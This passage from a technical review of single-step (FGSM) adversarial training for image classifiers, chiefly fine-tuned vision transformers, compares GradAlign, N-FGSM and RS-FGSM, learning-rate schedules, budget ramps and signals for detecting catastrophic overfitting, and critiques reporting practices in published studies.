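GradAlign leaves the FGSM attack as it is and adds a term to the training loss. For an FGSM perturbation δ and uniform noise η within the budget, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 minus the gradient alignment described earlier, and the weight λ sets its strength. The penalty does not depend on the size of the gradients, so it does not force the network to become less sensitive overall. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared GradAlign with two penalties that do depend on size, adding each to FGSM training on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, all three prevented collapse. At ε = 16, GradAlign reached 28.9% accuracy against PGD-50, and a penalty on the change in the gradient reached 25.4%. A penalty on the gradient's squared length was unreliable,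 averaging 13.6% with a standard deviation of 11.2.

FGSM already computes the gradient at x, but the penalty also needs the gradient at x + η, which takes another forward and backward pass. Because the penalty is computed from gradients, differentiating it with respect to the weights requires backpropagating through the earlier backward computations, which is called double backpropagation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown compared with FGSM, equivalent to about six passes per update.

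The best λ depends on the budget and the data. On CIFAR-10, the chosen λ was 0.2 at ε = 8 and 2.0 at ε = 16, with intermediate values between those budgets (0.63 at ε = 12). It was 2.5 on SVHN at ε = 8 and only 0.01 on ImageNet at ε = 4. At ε = 16 on CIFAR-10, any λ from 0.25 to 4 gave close to the best result, but some runs collapsed with smaller values.

De Jorge and colleagues compared GradAlign with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, again with an 18-layer ResNet. These are accuracies against PGD-50 in percent, averaged over three seeds:

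| Training method | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RS-FGSM | 66.1 | 46.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 67.1 | 48.1 | 36.4 | 27.7 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 67.1 | 48.1 | 34.5 | 26.6 |
| PGD-10 | 68.3 | 51.3 | 39.9 | 32.2 |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign with a third of the computation. Both methods prevent collapse, but their one-step attacks are still weaker than ten-step attacks. They remained behind PGD-10, and the gap grew with the perturbation budget.

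### What the safeguards do in fine-tuning

Zhao and Bagchi compared plain FGSM, RS-FGSM (with a step of 1.25ε) and GradAlign (with λ = 0.2) for fine-tuning Swin-B from robust weights on Caltech256 at ε = 8. The accuracies below are percentages against PGD-10, and the last column is calculated from their training times.

| Parameters trained | FGSM | RS-FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign | Extra minutes for GradAlign |
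|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.13 | 49.36 | 49.64 | 97.6 |
| Head only | 52.21 | 52.07 | 52.40 | 97.2 |
| Biases and head | 55.50 | 55.21 | 55.80 | 96.9 |
| Adapters and head | 56.86 | 56.47 | 56.88 | 100.2 |
| Average | 53.68 | 53.28 | 53.68 | 98.0 |

Plain FGSM, RS-FGSM and GradAlign are nearly equal in accuracy. GradAlign had the same average robust accuracy as FGSM but took 51% longer, and its average natural accuracy was 0.6 points lower. RS-FGSM took no extra time. It was slightly less robust than FGSM with all four sets of trained parameters, by 0.4 points on average, and 0.2 points more accurate on unmodified images. A slightly weaker attack would produce both differences, and RS-FGSM moves pixel values only 0.86ε along the gradient direction on average. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, where FGSM does not collapse, RS-FGSM also trails it, by one point. Zhao and Bagchi report one figure per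 setting with no measure of spread, so gaps this small could also be due to chance.

The extra time for GradAlign is suspiciously short, within about a minute of the time one attack step took in the same experiments, whichever parameters were trained. The second gradient alone should take about as long as one attack step, which leaves no time for double backpropagation. One possible reason is that the code computed the penalty without differentiating it with respect to the weights. In that case the penalty had no effect on training, and the GradAlign column repeats the FGSM runs. Timings alone can't confirm this, and other shortcuts, such as applying the penalty to only part of each batch, could also reduce the time.

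### Why no benefit could appear

Even a correctly working safeguard could not have improved much on FGSM in this experiment. Suppose that plain FGSM collapses to 0% in a fraction p of runs and otherwise reaches robust accuracy r, while the safeguarded method collapses in a fraction q of runs and otherwise reaches r′. The average benefit of the safeguard is

$$(1-q)\,r' - (1-p)\,r$$

If neither method collapses, this reduces to r′ − r, the small difference between two working attacks, which does not measure how well the safeguard prevents collapse. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, FGSM, N-FGSM and GradAlign are within 0.05 points of each other, but at ε = 8 the difference between plain FGSM and the other two is 48 points.

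Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same thing when they added GradAlign to PGD-2 training on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, where PGD-2 was stable, the penalty lowered accuracy against PGD-50 from 48.4% to 47.8%. At ε = 16, where PGD-2 often collapsed, it raised average accuracy from 9.9% to 29.8%.

Zhao and Bagchi conclude that regularization is unnecessary in robust transfer learning. Their results support this for Swin-B on Caltech256 at ε = 8, but don't show whether the safeguards would help FGSM work at larger perturbation budgets.

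The results from ordinary weights are mixed. In the ViT-B experiments in *Blacksmith*, plain FGSM collapsed in 14 or 15 of 30 runs and RS-FGSM in 20. N-FGSM, which uses larger noise and no clipping, collapsed in only 7. The comparison did not include GradAlign, so whether it would help from ordinary weights is unknown.

### A test at larger budgets

Budgets of 12 and 16 would be more informative for fine-tuning from robust weights, because full fine-tuning of Swin-B with plain FGSM collapsed at both. The comparison would include FGSM with the full step, FGSM with a step of 0.875ε, RS-FGSM, N-FGSM and GradAlign, with PGD-7 as a reference. The shorter FGSM step separates the effect of perturbation length from that of noise. If it prevents collapse as well as RS-FGSM does, the random start adds no protection. If only N-FGSM and GradAlign prevent collapse, a smoother loss matters more than a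 shorter perturbation.

For the results to be meaningful, λ should rise with the perturbation budget, as it did on CIFAR-10, and the code has to differentiate the penalty. The experiments should also report robust accuracy at both the last epoch and the best one. At ε = 12, the best epoch of the collapsed FGSM run was only 3.2 points behind PGD-7, so comparing only the best epochs would hide most of a safeguard's benefit.

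The test would also need several seeds. On ImageNet at ε = 6, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw RS-FGSM collapse but not plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with RS-FGSM reaching 16.5% accuracy against PGD-50 and FGSM 0.08%. Neither group reports repeated runs at that setting, and a single fine-tuning run per method could be misleading in the same way.

At Zhao and Bagchi's speeds, and with a threefold slowdown for GradAlign, running all six methods would take about 40 hours on one A100 for each budget and seed, or about 240 hours for three seeds at both budgets.

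Adding BitFit at ε = 16 would test whether random starts, step size changes or gradient regularization can close its 11.2-point gap to PGD-7. If the weak single step causes the gap, none of them should close much of it.

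## Learning-rate schedule and training length

The ViT-B runs that collapsed in *Blacksmith* and the stable runs of Zhao and Bagchi differed in learning-rate schedule and number of epochs. Only *Blacksmith* compares two schedules for one-step fine-tuning of a transformer, and the schedule greatly affected how many runs collapsed.

### What a schedule does to the weights

The learning rate η scales every weight update. Most of the experiments here use SGD with momentum, which updates the weights θ by

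$$v \leftarrow \mu v + g, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta v$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and μ is usually 0.9. If no gradient is longer than G, then v is never longer than G/(1 − μ) = 10G. The total distance the weights travel is therefore at most 10G times the sum of the learning rates over all updates. That sum is a rough measure of how far a schedule lets a network move from its starting weights.

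Three kinds of schedule matter here:

- A cyclic schedule raises the rate linearly from zero to a peak halfway through training and lowers it linearly back to zero, so the largest updates come in the middle. Wong and colleagues set the peak as high as they could without making the training loss diverge, which was 0.2 for RS-FGSM.
- A step schedule holds the rate constant and divides it by ten at fixed epochs. Papers often call it "multi-step", which has nothing to do with multi-step attacks.
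- A warm-up raises the rate from near zero over the first few epochs, before a step or cosine schedule takes over. It keeps updates small while a new classification head is still random.

The table lists the learning rate summed over epochs for several runs. Zhao and Bagchi's rows use their default rate, which they adjusted for each setting.

| Training run | Epochs | Highest rate | Schedule | Sum of rates |
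|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.2 | Cyclic | 3.0 |
| *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, CIFAR-10 | 110 | 0.1 | Cuts at epochs 100 and 105 | 10.1 |
| Zhao and Bagchi, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Flowers | 20 | 0.05 | Cuts after epochs 5 and 15 | 0.3 |
| Zhao and Bagchi, Caltech256 and Dogs | 40 | 0.05 | Cuts after epochs 10 and 30 | 0.6 |

By this measure, Zhao and Bagchi's networks could move a tenth as far on CIFAR-10 as those of Wong and colleagues. Without the two learning-rate cuts, Zhao and Bagchi's 20 epochs would add up to 1.0. The comparison is crude because the architectures and gradient sizes differ.

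### Two schedules for ViT-B

Salmani and colleagues trained ViT-B with each attack under both a step schedule and a cyclic one, and they put the results of the worse schedule in an appendix. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the accuracies against PGD-30 were:

| Training attack | Step schedule (%) | Cyclic schedule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.93 ± 14.05 | 9.47 ± 13.39 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.23 ± 0.93 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
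| N-FGSM | 31.4 ± 22.2 | 31.49 ± 22.27 |
| PGD-2 | 41.7 ± 0.33 | 43.51 ± 0.13 |

The schedule made a large difference only to RS-FGSM, which collapsed in all three runs with the cyclic schedule and in none of the three with the step schedule. If the schedule had no effect, three collapses among six runs would all fall in the cyclic group one time in 20. Under each schedule, FGSM collapsed in two of three runs and N-FGSM in one of three.

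At larger budgets the cyclic schedule was clearly worse for one-step attacks. Inferring the number of collapsed runs from the means and deviations, as before, gives these totals over all five budgets, out of 15 runs per cell:

| Training attack | CIFAR-10, step | CIFAR-10, cyclic | CIFAR-100, step | CIFAR-100, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 or 6 | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| RS-FGSM | 6 | 13 | 14 | 14 |
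| N-FGSM | 2 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| PGD-2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the cyclic schedule, 69 of the 90 one-step runs collapsed, compared with 41 or 42 with the step schedule. Many of the cyclic runs also lost most of their natural accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, RS-FGSM had 38.4% natural accuracy with the cyclic schedule and 88.7% with the step schedule. PGD-2 reached 90.0% with a cyclic schedule at the same budget, so this kind of schedule doesn't by itself stop ViT-B from learning the task.

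Salmani and colleagues conclude that collapse is more likely and robust accuracy is lower with the cyclic schedule for one-step attacks and with the step schedule for PGD-2. For PGD-2, the claim about collapse is wrong. None of its 30 runs with the step schedule collapsed, while one with the cyclic schedule did, at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10. The claim about accuracy is right in nine of the ten settings, where PGD-2's robust accuracy was 1.3 to 5.1 points lower with the step schedule. In the tenth, where the cyclic run collapsed, the step schedule had the higher average (20.2% against 15.9%), but the two cyclic runs that did not collapse reached about 23.8%.

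### A result that is hard to believe

The N-FGSM results on CIFAR-100 also contradict the conclusion. At ε = 12, N-FGSM averaged 25.25% with the cyclic schedule and 6.38% with the step schedule, and at ε = 14 it averaged 22.39% and 10.29%. Taken at face value, these figures would also contradict the claim that Blacksmith beats every one-step method, since Blacksmith (RS) reached only 16.96% at ε = 12.

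But 25.25% at ε = 12 is higher than the best average in the main comparison on CIFAR-100 at ε = 8, which was 24.58% against a much weaker attack. The figures at ε = 10 are just as odd. The mean and deviation for CIFAR-100 imply one surviving cyclic run with about 36% robust accuracy, nearly twice Blacksmith (RS)'s 20%. On CIFAR-10, the one surviving run had about 20%, half of what N-FGSM's surviving runs reached with the step schedule.

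Each of these numbers would look normal on the other dataset. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the N-FGSM entries for ε = 10, 12 and 14 between the two tables. If they were swapped back, N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 would have nearly the same accuracy under both schedules at ε = 12 and 14, and on CIFAR-100 it would collapse in every cyclic run at those budgets, consistent with the paper's conclusion. The total of 69 collapses would not change.

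But a swap can't explain the CIFAR-100 result at ε = 8, where the cyclic mean of 16.85% and deviation of 16.32 require at least one run above 38%, which is also implausible. PGD-30 may also have missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack would have found. These results are weak evidence in either direction until someone reruns the settings.

### Why the cause is still unclear

The *Blacksmith* comparison shows that the schedule matters, but it does not show which of its properties is responsible. The paper gives no peak rate for the baselines' cyclic schedule, and no starting rate for their step schedule or the points at which the rate drops. The two schedules may differ in their highest rate, in the sum of their rates and in when the large updates occur. A lower peak might have made the cyclic schedule as safe as the step schedule.

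Zhao and Bagchi's experiments can't fill the gap because they never varied the schedule while holding everything else fixed. Every run used the same schedule shape, and tuning the starting rate may have hidden some collapses, as explained earlier. Their runs also started from robust weights, so a run could be stable because of the weights, the early cut or the tuning.

This schedule does not always prevent collapse. In their sweep of perturbation budgets, full fine-tuning of Swin-B on Caltech256 collapsed at ε = 12 even with this schedule.

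### Training length

Wong and colleagues varied the number of epochs under a cyclic schedule to find the shortest run that reached 45% accuracy against PGD-50, which was 15 epochs for RS-FGSM. They report no experiment that tests whether longer training makes collapse more likely.

Other results for networks trained from random weights conflict. Kim and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet with RS-FGSM at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, and it permanently lost its robustness after about epoch 71. *Bag of Tricks* trained a similar network with the same attack, budget and dataset for 110 epochs, and it finished with 45.4% accuracy against PGD-50 and 41.0% against AutoAttack. This appears to be a single run, but it shows that long training doesn't always cause collapse.

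The same study contains better evidence that length can matter. To stabilize plain FGSM, it masked a random share of each image's pixels, setting them to zero before computing the attack. Without masking, the network collapsed at around epoch 11, when the learning rate was still at its starting value of 0.1. With 10% or 20% of the pixels masked, the network stayed robust until nearly the end of the 110 epochs, and then its robust accuracy fell to 0.0%. Masking 30% prevented collapse. The 10% and 20% runs would have looked stable if they had been stopped at epoch 30.

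Those late collapses happened near the learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105. *Bag of Tricks* doesn't investigate whether the cuts triggered them, but they may have, since a smaller rate lets a network fit its training examples, including the FGSM examples, more closely. If so, an early cut like Zhao and Bagchi's would not always prevent collapse, even though it limits how far the weights can move.

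In the same study, a compact vision transformer trained from random weights on the same 110-epoch schedule didn't collapse at ε = 8 or ε = 16, although its robust accuracy fluctuated more at ε = 16. The sum of its learning rates was more than 30 times that of Zhao and Bagchi's 20-epoch default, so a large sum doesn't always make a transformer collapse.

The shorter training alone could explain why Zhao and Bagchi's CIFAR-10 run with ViT-B survived, but it would not make a method reliably stable. Two of the three FGSM runs in *Blacksmith* collapsed within 30 epochs. If collapse is equally likely in every epoch, a run would survive 30 epochs with probability 1/3 and 20 epochs with probability (1/3)^(20/30), or about 48%. Training for ten fewer epochs would then lower the risk of collapse from 67% to 52%.

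Their Oxford Flowers102 runs, in which FGSM stayed stable, had too few updates to show much about whether collapse would come later. The dataset has 2,040 training images, so a 20-epoch run at a batch size of 128 has 320 updates (16 per epoch), fewer than the 391 in a single epoch on CIFAR-10.

### Raising ε during fine-tuning

The perturbation budget can also follow a schedule. With ordinary weights, Ngnawé and colleagues began the attacks at epoch T₁ and raised the budget linearly until it reached its target ε at epoch T₂. At any epoch t between them, the budget is ε(t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁).

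They based T₁ = 12 on the epoch at which Swin-B, fine-tuned on the aircraft dataset without attacks, reached 90% of its final accuracy, which was epoch 11. They based T₂ = 37 on the average delay before networks trained at a fixed budget began to learn the task.

The ramp gave higher robust accuracy than a fixed budget in 28 of 30 combinations of network and dataset at ε = 8, and in 21 of 30 at ε = 4. These results concern the slow start described earlier. They are not direct evidence about catastrophic overfitting under FGSM, because the training attack was seven-step APGD.

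For Swin-B on the car dataset, they varied both settings. The accuracies are in percent, and robust accuracy is against APGD with ten steps:

| T₁ | T₂ | Natural, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 31.9 |
| 0 | 12 | 36.2 | 10.5 | 40.2 |
| 0 | 50 | 75.4 | 19.9 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 74.8 | 26.0 | 48.6 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 30 | 78.1 | 26.6 | 47.3 |
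| 12 | 37 | 78.0 | 23.5 | 43.2 |
| 25 | 50 | 81.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 |

The row with T₁ = T₂ = 12 is the abrupt switch mentioned earlier. Its drop is a different failure from catastrophic overfitting, although it looks similarly sudden. Natural accuracy also fell to near chance, and the attack had seven steps. Robust accuracy was best when the network had 20 to 25 epochs at the full budget. With no epochs at the full budget, the network kept its natural accuracy but gained much less robustness.

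When fine-tuning starts from robust weights, the ramp can raise natural accuracy but lower robust accuracy. At ε = 4, it lowered the robust accuracy of a robustly pretrained ViT-B by 8.5 points on the aircraft dataset and 5.9 on cars. On Caltech256, robust accuracy barely changed and natural accuracy rose by 3.6 points. The twelve epochs without an attack probably erase much of the inherited robustness, since full fine-tuning on unmodified images erases almost all of it.

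A ramp might still help one-step training from ordinary weights. The error in FGSM's linear approximation grows faster than the budget, so starting with a small budget would let training flatten the loss while a single step is still a good attack. A ramp would also shorten the time at risk, since with T₁ = 12, T₂ = 37 and a target of ε = 12, the budget exceeds 8 only after epoch 28. But the epochs without an attack could make the loss more curved than it was at the start, and FGSM would then be a poor attack when the ramp began. The nearest evidence comes from Debenedetti and colleagues, whose short ramp slightly improved training from random weights, but they didn't count collapses.

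### Which explanations have been tested

If weight drift causes collapse, as Pan proposes, then larger or more numerous updates should make collapse more likely. The *Blacksmith* schedules fit this if the cyclic one had the larger sum of learning rates, but whether it did is unknown. The compact transformer that did not collapse in 110 epochs at a high learning rate fits less well.

Salmani and colleagues suggest almost the opposite for their method, Blacksmith. They train on one of its two kinds of batch with a trapezoidal schedule, which reaches the peak learning rate sooner than a cyclic one, and they write that this prevents catastrophic overfitting. They report no run without this schedule, and their text and figure differ on which kind of batch uses it.

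None of these explanations has had a controlled test on a pretrained transformer. One test would compare two schedules with the same sum of rates. Over 30 epochs, a cyclic schedule with a peak of 0.2 adds up to 3.0, and so does a step schedule that starts at 0.123 and drops tenfold after epochs 24 and 27. If RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 collapsed under only one of them, the cause would have to be the timing or the peak of the rate, not the total distance the weights could move. At the speed *Blacksmith* reports, five seeds of each would take about 40 hours on one P100.

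## Detecting collapse during fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning, BitFit and adapters have all collapsed at some budget, so one-step adversarial training with any of them should include checks for collapse. The training loss doesn't help, because it measures only the one-step attack and usually falls during a collapse. Most of the other signals researchers have used change at about the same time as the collapse, so they can help limit the damage but give little advance notice.

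### Checking with a stronger attack

Wong and colleagues attack one minibatch of training images with PGD-5 at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. Training images suffice because a collapsed network fails on them too when they are attacked with PGD. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, an epoch of FGSM training has 391 updates of two passes each, or 782 passes, so the five passes for PGD-5 add about 0.6%.

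Comparing PGD accuracy with FGSM accuracy makes the check more informative. In plain FGSM training, the FGSM accuracy takes no extra computation, because the network already classifies the FGSM images to compute the training loss. A widening gap between the two accuracies confirms a collapse but gives little warning, since in the ResNet-18 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, the PGD and FGSM losses stayed close until the collapse.

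Accuracy measured on one minibatch is a noisy estimate. At 40% accuracy, a batch of 128 images gives a standard error of 4.3 points, and the difference between checks on two separate batches has a standard error of 6.1 points. A 20-point drop would therefore happen by chance in about one comparison in 2,000. If true accuracy is 12%, it cannot drop 20 points, but the model would get all 128 images wrong by chance less than once in ten million checks.

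For linear probing from robust weights, the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a better signal of collapse than a drop in PGD accuracy, which might be small even if the attack stops working.

### The cost of a PGD-10 check every 50 updates

Suppose that a check uses k attack steps on a fraction m of a batch, once every n updates. FGSM training takes about 2n passes between checks, so the overhead is roughly

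$$\frac{k\,m}{2n}$$

Running PGD-10 on a full batch every 50 updates adds 10 passes to every 100 training passes, or 10%. Classifying the attacked images afterwards adds less than one more pass.

The measured cost depends on which parameters one trains, because an update takes less time when most of the network is frozen. The attack-step times calculated earlier from Zhao and Bagchi's Swin-B runs on Caltech256 give these estimates:

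| Parameters trained | FGSM run (minutes) | Added by the checks (minutes) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 231.4 | 19.3 | 8.3% |
| Biases and head | 199.6 | 19.3 | 9.7% |
| Adapters and head | 198.3 | 19.9 | 10.1% |
| Head only | 139.8 | 19.3 | 13.8% |

Full fine-tuning with FGSM and these checks would take about 251 minutes, 31% of the time that PGD-7 training takes.

Checking every 50 updates and saving the weights after each check the model passes means that a collapse wastes at most 50 updates of good training, compared with up to 391 when checking once per epoch on CIFAR-10. Only the latest good checkpoint is needed, which for ViT-B takes about 344 MB at 32-bit precision. Checking this often doesn't catch a collapse halfway, since a convolutional network can lose its robustness within 18 updates.

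Checking every 50 updates can still miss a collapse that reverses within a few batches, as one did in Li and colleagues' runs on convolutional networks. Running PGD-10 on a full batch every 10 updates would add 50% to training compute. Running PGD-5 on a quarter of a batch (32 images) at the same interval would add only about 6%, but it would detect only large drops in robust accuracy.

### Signals that need less computation

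*Gradient alignment* compares the input gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. FGSM without a random start already computes the gradient at the image, so measuring alignment takes one extra pass per checked batch. The measurement isn't used for training, so it doesn't need the double backpropagation that makes the GradAlign penalty slow. Only a sharp drop in alignment is informative, and in the ResNet-18 the drop came in the same epoch as the collapse.

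Counting *abnormal adversarial examples*, whose loss falls when the attack is added, takes almost no extra computation. One-step training already computes each image's loss at the starting point of the attack and again at the attacked image, so counting only requires comparing the two. Dropout in a transformer would add noise to this comparison, because the two passes would use different random masks. Lin and colleagues also added a penalty on these examples to the training loss, which lengthened an epoch from 11.0 to 11.2 seconds.

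Only a surge in abnormal examples indicates a collapse. A few are normal, and Lin and colleagues also found some in networks they trained with multi-step attacks. In their RS-FGSM run, the count rose from 0 to 70 over the same few updates in which robust accuracy fell to nearly zero.

They also measured how far the attack moved the network's output scores. For abnormal examples, the movement was 13 times its earlier size when the collapse began and about 62 times at its peak. For the other examples, the increase came an epoch later. Averaging over all images therefore shows the change later than tracking the abnormal examples separately.

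*Two-step distortion* is the length of the perturbation that a two-step Frank-Wolfe attack produces, relative to the longest possible one. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* reports that this length is strongly correlated with catastrophic overfitting. The attack's first step is FGSM. It then computes the gradient at the FGSM image and takes a weighted average of the two sign patterns. If the weights are α₀ and α₁, which add up to 1, and a fraction q of the input values change sign between the steps, the relative length is

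$$\sqrt{1 - 4\alpha_0\alpha_1 q}$$

The length is 1 if no signs change. With equal weights and unrelated gradients, half of the signs change and the length falls to 0.71. Plain FGSM training already runs a backward pass on the FGSM image, and the same pass can return the pixel gradient, so the signal takes little extra computation in full fine-tuning. When most layers are frozen, it takes up to one extra pass.

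In principle, this signal can change before robustness is lost. The earlier example of collapse used the score s(t) = 1 − at + (a − 0.5)t² along the attack direction. Its slope at the full step is a − 1, so the gradient at the FGSM image reverses once a exceeds 1, but a multi-step attack succeeds only once a exceeds about 3.41. The signal is less clear-cut in real networks. Distortion also declines gradually in healthy adversarial training, because stronger attacks become more useful as the network improves, so a slow decline is a weak reason to stop.

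The Frank-Wolfe method uses the distortion to adjust training instead of stopping it. It runs the two-step attack on a few batches and, if the distortion is too low, uses more attack steps on the batches that follow.

### A signal measured on a vision transformer

The *Blacksmith* experiments include a signal designed for transformers. Its inventors attack a random training batch with PGD-30 and compare the network's internal vectors on the attacked and original images. If γₖ is the Euclidean length of the difference after layer k, the growth ratio for the 12-layer ViT-B is

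$$\gamma^* = \frac{\gamma_{12}}{\gamma_6}$$

A high ratio means the second half of the network amplifies the disturbance that the first half passes on. During N-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the ratio jumped at epoch 8, when the collapse occurred. It was lower with PGD-2 training and lower still with PGD-10.

The growth ratio is a poor way to detect collapse because the PGD-30 attack used to compute it already gives the network's robust accuracy. Running the attack on one batch takes 30 passes, about 4% of an epoch with batches of 128. The ratio is more useful for locating the damage, though it could miss a collapse that begins in the early layers. If only the first half of the network starts to amplify perturbations more, γ₆ and γ₁₂ grow together and the ratio may hardly change.

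The table compares the signals for training with plain FGSM:

| Signal | Extra passes per checked batch | Timing in the reported collapse | Tested on a collapsing transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 accuracy | 5 | At the collapse | With PGD-10, in fine-tuning |
| Gradient alignment | 1 | Same epoch | No |
| Abnormal examples | About 0 | A few earlier, surge in the same epoch | No |
| Two-step distortion | 0 to 1 | Gradual fall as the network collapses | No |
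| Growth ratio | 30 | Same epoch | Yes, in ViT-B |

The "No" entries mean that no published test appears to exist. Lin's doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), includes vision transformer results for two later studies of overfitting but not for the abnormal-example study. Until someone tests the low-compute signals on transformers, it is sensible to count abnormal examples in every batch and run PGD-10 both at fixed intervals and whenever the count jumps.

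### How much early stopping recovers

Stopping before a collapse saves a robust network, but usually not the best one. The table compares one-step networks from before their collapse with multi-step networks. The Swin-B figures come from the best epochs of runs that later collapsed, the checkpoints that perfectly timed early stopping would have saved.

| Network and budget | One-step training | Multi-step training | Gap |
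|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 from random weights, FGSM, ε = 8 | 38.9 | 50.7 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18 from random weights, RS-FGSM, ε = 16 | 22.2 | 30.7 | 8.4 |
| Swin-B, full fine-tuning, FGSM, ε = 12 | 37.7 | 40.9 | 3.2 |
| Swin-B, full fine-tuning, FGSM, ε = 16 | 24.5 | 34.5 | 10.0 |
| Swin-B, adapters, FGSM, ε = 16 | 26.9 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

These accuracies are percentages, measured against PGD-50 for the ResNets and PGD-10 for Swin-B. The first row comes from Wong and colleagues and the second from Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

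The learning-rate schedule probably affects the size of the loss. Wong and colleagues' FGSM run stopped after about 19 of 30 epochs, judging by the training times they report. The learning rate in their cyclic schedule was still about 0.15 then, close to its peak of 0.2, so the network never had a period of small updates in which to settle. Zhao and Bagchi cut the rate tenfold after a quarter of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of their runs has already had many small updates.

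Early stopping also helps little if a run collapses in its second epoch, because the saved network has barely learned the task. One could instead reload the last good checkpoint and continue with PGD or a lower learning rate. Li and colleagues restored a collapsed convolutional network's robustness by briefly switching to PGD, but nobody appears to have tried either option on a fine-tuned transformer.

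### Results that conceal a collapse

Zhao and Bagchi report each run's highest PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, so full fine-tuning with FGSM at ε = 12 appears to lose only 3.2 points compared with PGD-7, even though the FGSM run later collapsed. Someone who copied the recipe and kept the final weights would get a much less robust network than the table suggests.

Choosing the best epoch on the test set also makes the scores slightly too high, because the maximum of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. It gives the FGSM run a kind of early stopping that a practitioner couldn't use, since it depends on the test labels. The bias applies to PGD-7 too, so it probably affects the gap between the two methods only slightly.

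Reporting only the final epoch, by contrast, makes a run that collapsed and recovered look as if it had been stable, and a run that collapsed in its last epoch look as if it had never been robust. Lin and colleagues report final networks without early stopping. This is the right choice for comparing how reliable the methods are, but it doesn't show how robust a model a practitioner could have kept by saving earlier checkpoints.

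Averages over seeds are also misleading because they combine stable runs with runs at zero robust accuracy, as in the *Blacksmith* results. Recovering the individual runs from a mean and standard deviation requires knowing which formula the researchers used. For example, Lin and colleagues report 9.95% ± 16.97 robust accuracy for the one-step method MultiGrad on CIFAR-10 at ε = 12. These figures fit one surviving run near 29.6% and two runs near 0.2% if the variance was computed by dividing by 2, rather than by 3 as it evidently was in *Blacksmith*. Reporting the accuracy of each run would remove this ambiguity.

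Leaving out FGSM accuracy, as *Blacksmith* does, also makes it hard to tell a collapse from training that went badly in some other way.

### Telling collapse from other failures

Possible causes of low robust accuracy in one-step fine-tuning include a training attack that collapsed, an attack that was too weak from the start, and a network that never learned the task. The measured robust accuracy may also be wrong because of *gradient masking*, in which a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Gradient masking makes robustness look too high, so it can conceal the other problems.

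| Cause | Natural accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy | How it develops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Usually well above chance | High or rising | Falls to near zero | Suddenly, after robust epochs |
| Weak training attack | High | Moderately above PGD | Lower than with PGD training | Present from early on, stable |
| Failure to learn | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | From the beginning |
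| Gradient masking | Often high | High | High, but AutoAttack is much lower | Can begin at any time |

The following steps separate them:

1. Record natural, FGSM and PGD-10 accuracy on the same images at least once per epoch, with dropout switched off. Use a sample of training images and a sample of held-out images. If PGD accuracy declines only on the held-out images, the cause is robust overfitting.
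2. Compare natural accuracy with that of a network that gives every image the most common label. If the two are about equal throughout, the network hasn't learned the task, and its robust accuracy contains no information about collapse.
3. Train the same network with PGD-7 under the same schedule and learning rate. If this run fails too, the settings or the budget are at fault. If it succeeds, the one-step attack is the likely cause.
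4. Look at when the gap between FGSM and PGD opened. A sudden gap indicates a collapse. A steady gap that is larger at larger budgets indicates a weak attack.
5. Run AutoAttack on the best and final networks. One of its four attacks, Square, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients, so masking does not stop it. For fully fine-tuned Swin-B at ε = 8, AutoAttack accuracy was 3 to 5 points below PGD-10 accuracy, so a gap of 15 points would be suspicious.
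6. Raise the budget of the test attack until PGD accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy stays well above zero even when the attack can change every pixel to any value, the attack is broken.

Steps 1 to 4 would settle some of the unclear cases in the published results. Zhao and Bagchi explain the failure of BitFit at ε = 24 in two different ways. Its natural accuracy was 71.4% at its most robust epoch, which a network that never learned the task could not reach. The remaining explanations are a collapse and a weak attack, and FGSM accuracy over the epochs would distinguish them. Adapters learned the task with PGD-7 at the same budget, so the open question is whether their FGSM run was briefly robust at an earlier stage. Answering it would require checks within the first epoch.

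### What a paper should report

A study of one-step fine-tuning should report enough for a reader to go through the same steps:

- natural, FGSM and PGD accuracy at the final epoch and at the best epoch, with the epoch number of each;
- a best epoch chosen on held-out images that are separate from the test set;
- the result of every seed, along with the number of runs that collapsed and the rule for counting them;
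- AutoAttack accuracy for every method, including the baselines and any networks that collapsed;
- every learning rate and schedule tried, including the ones that led to collapse;
- a multi-step run with the same settings.

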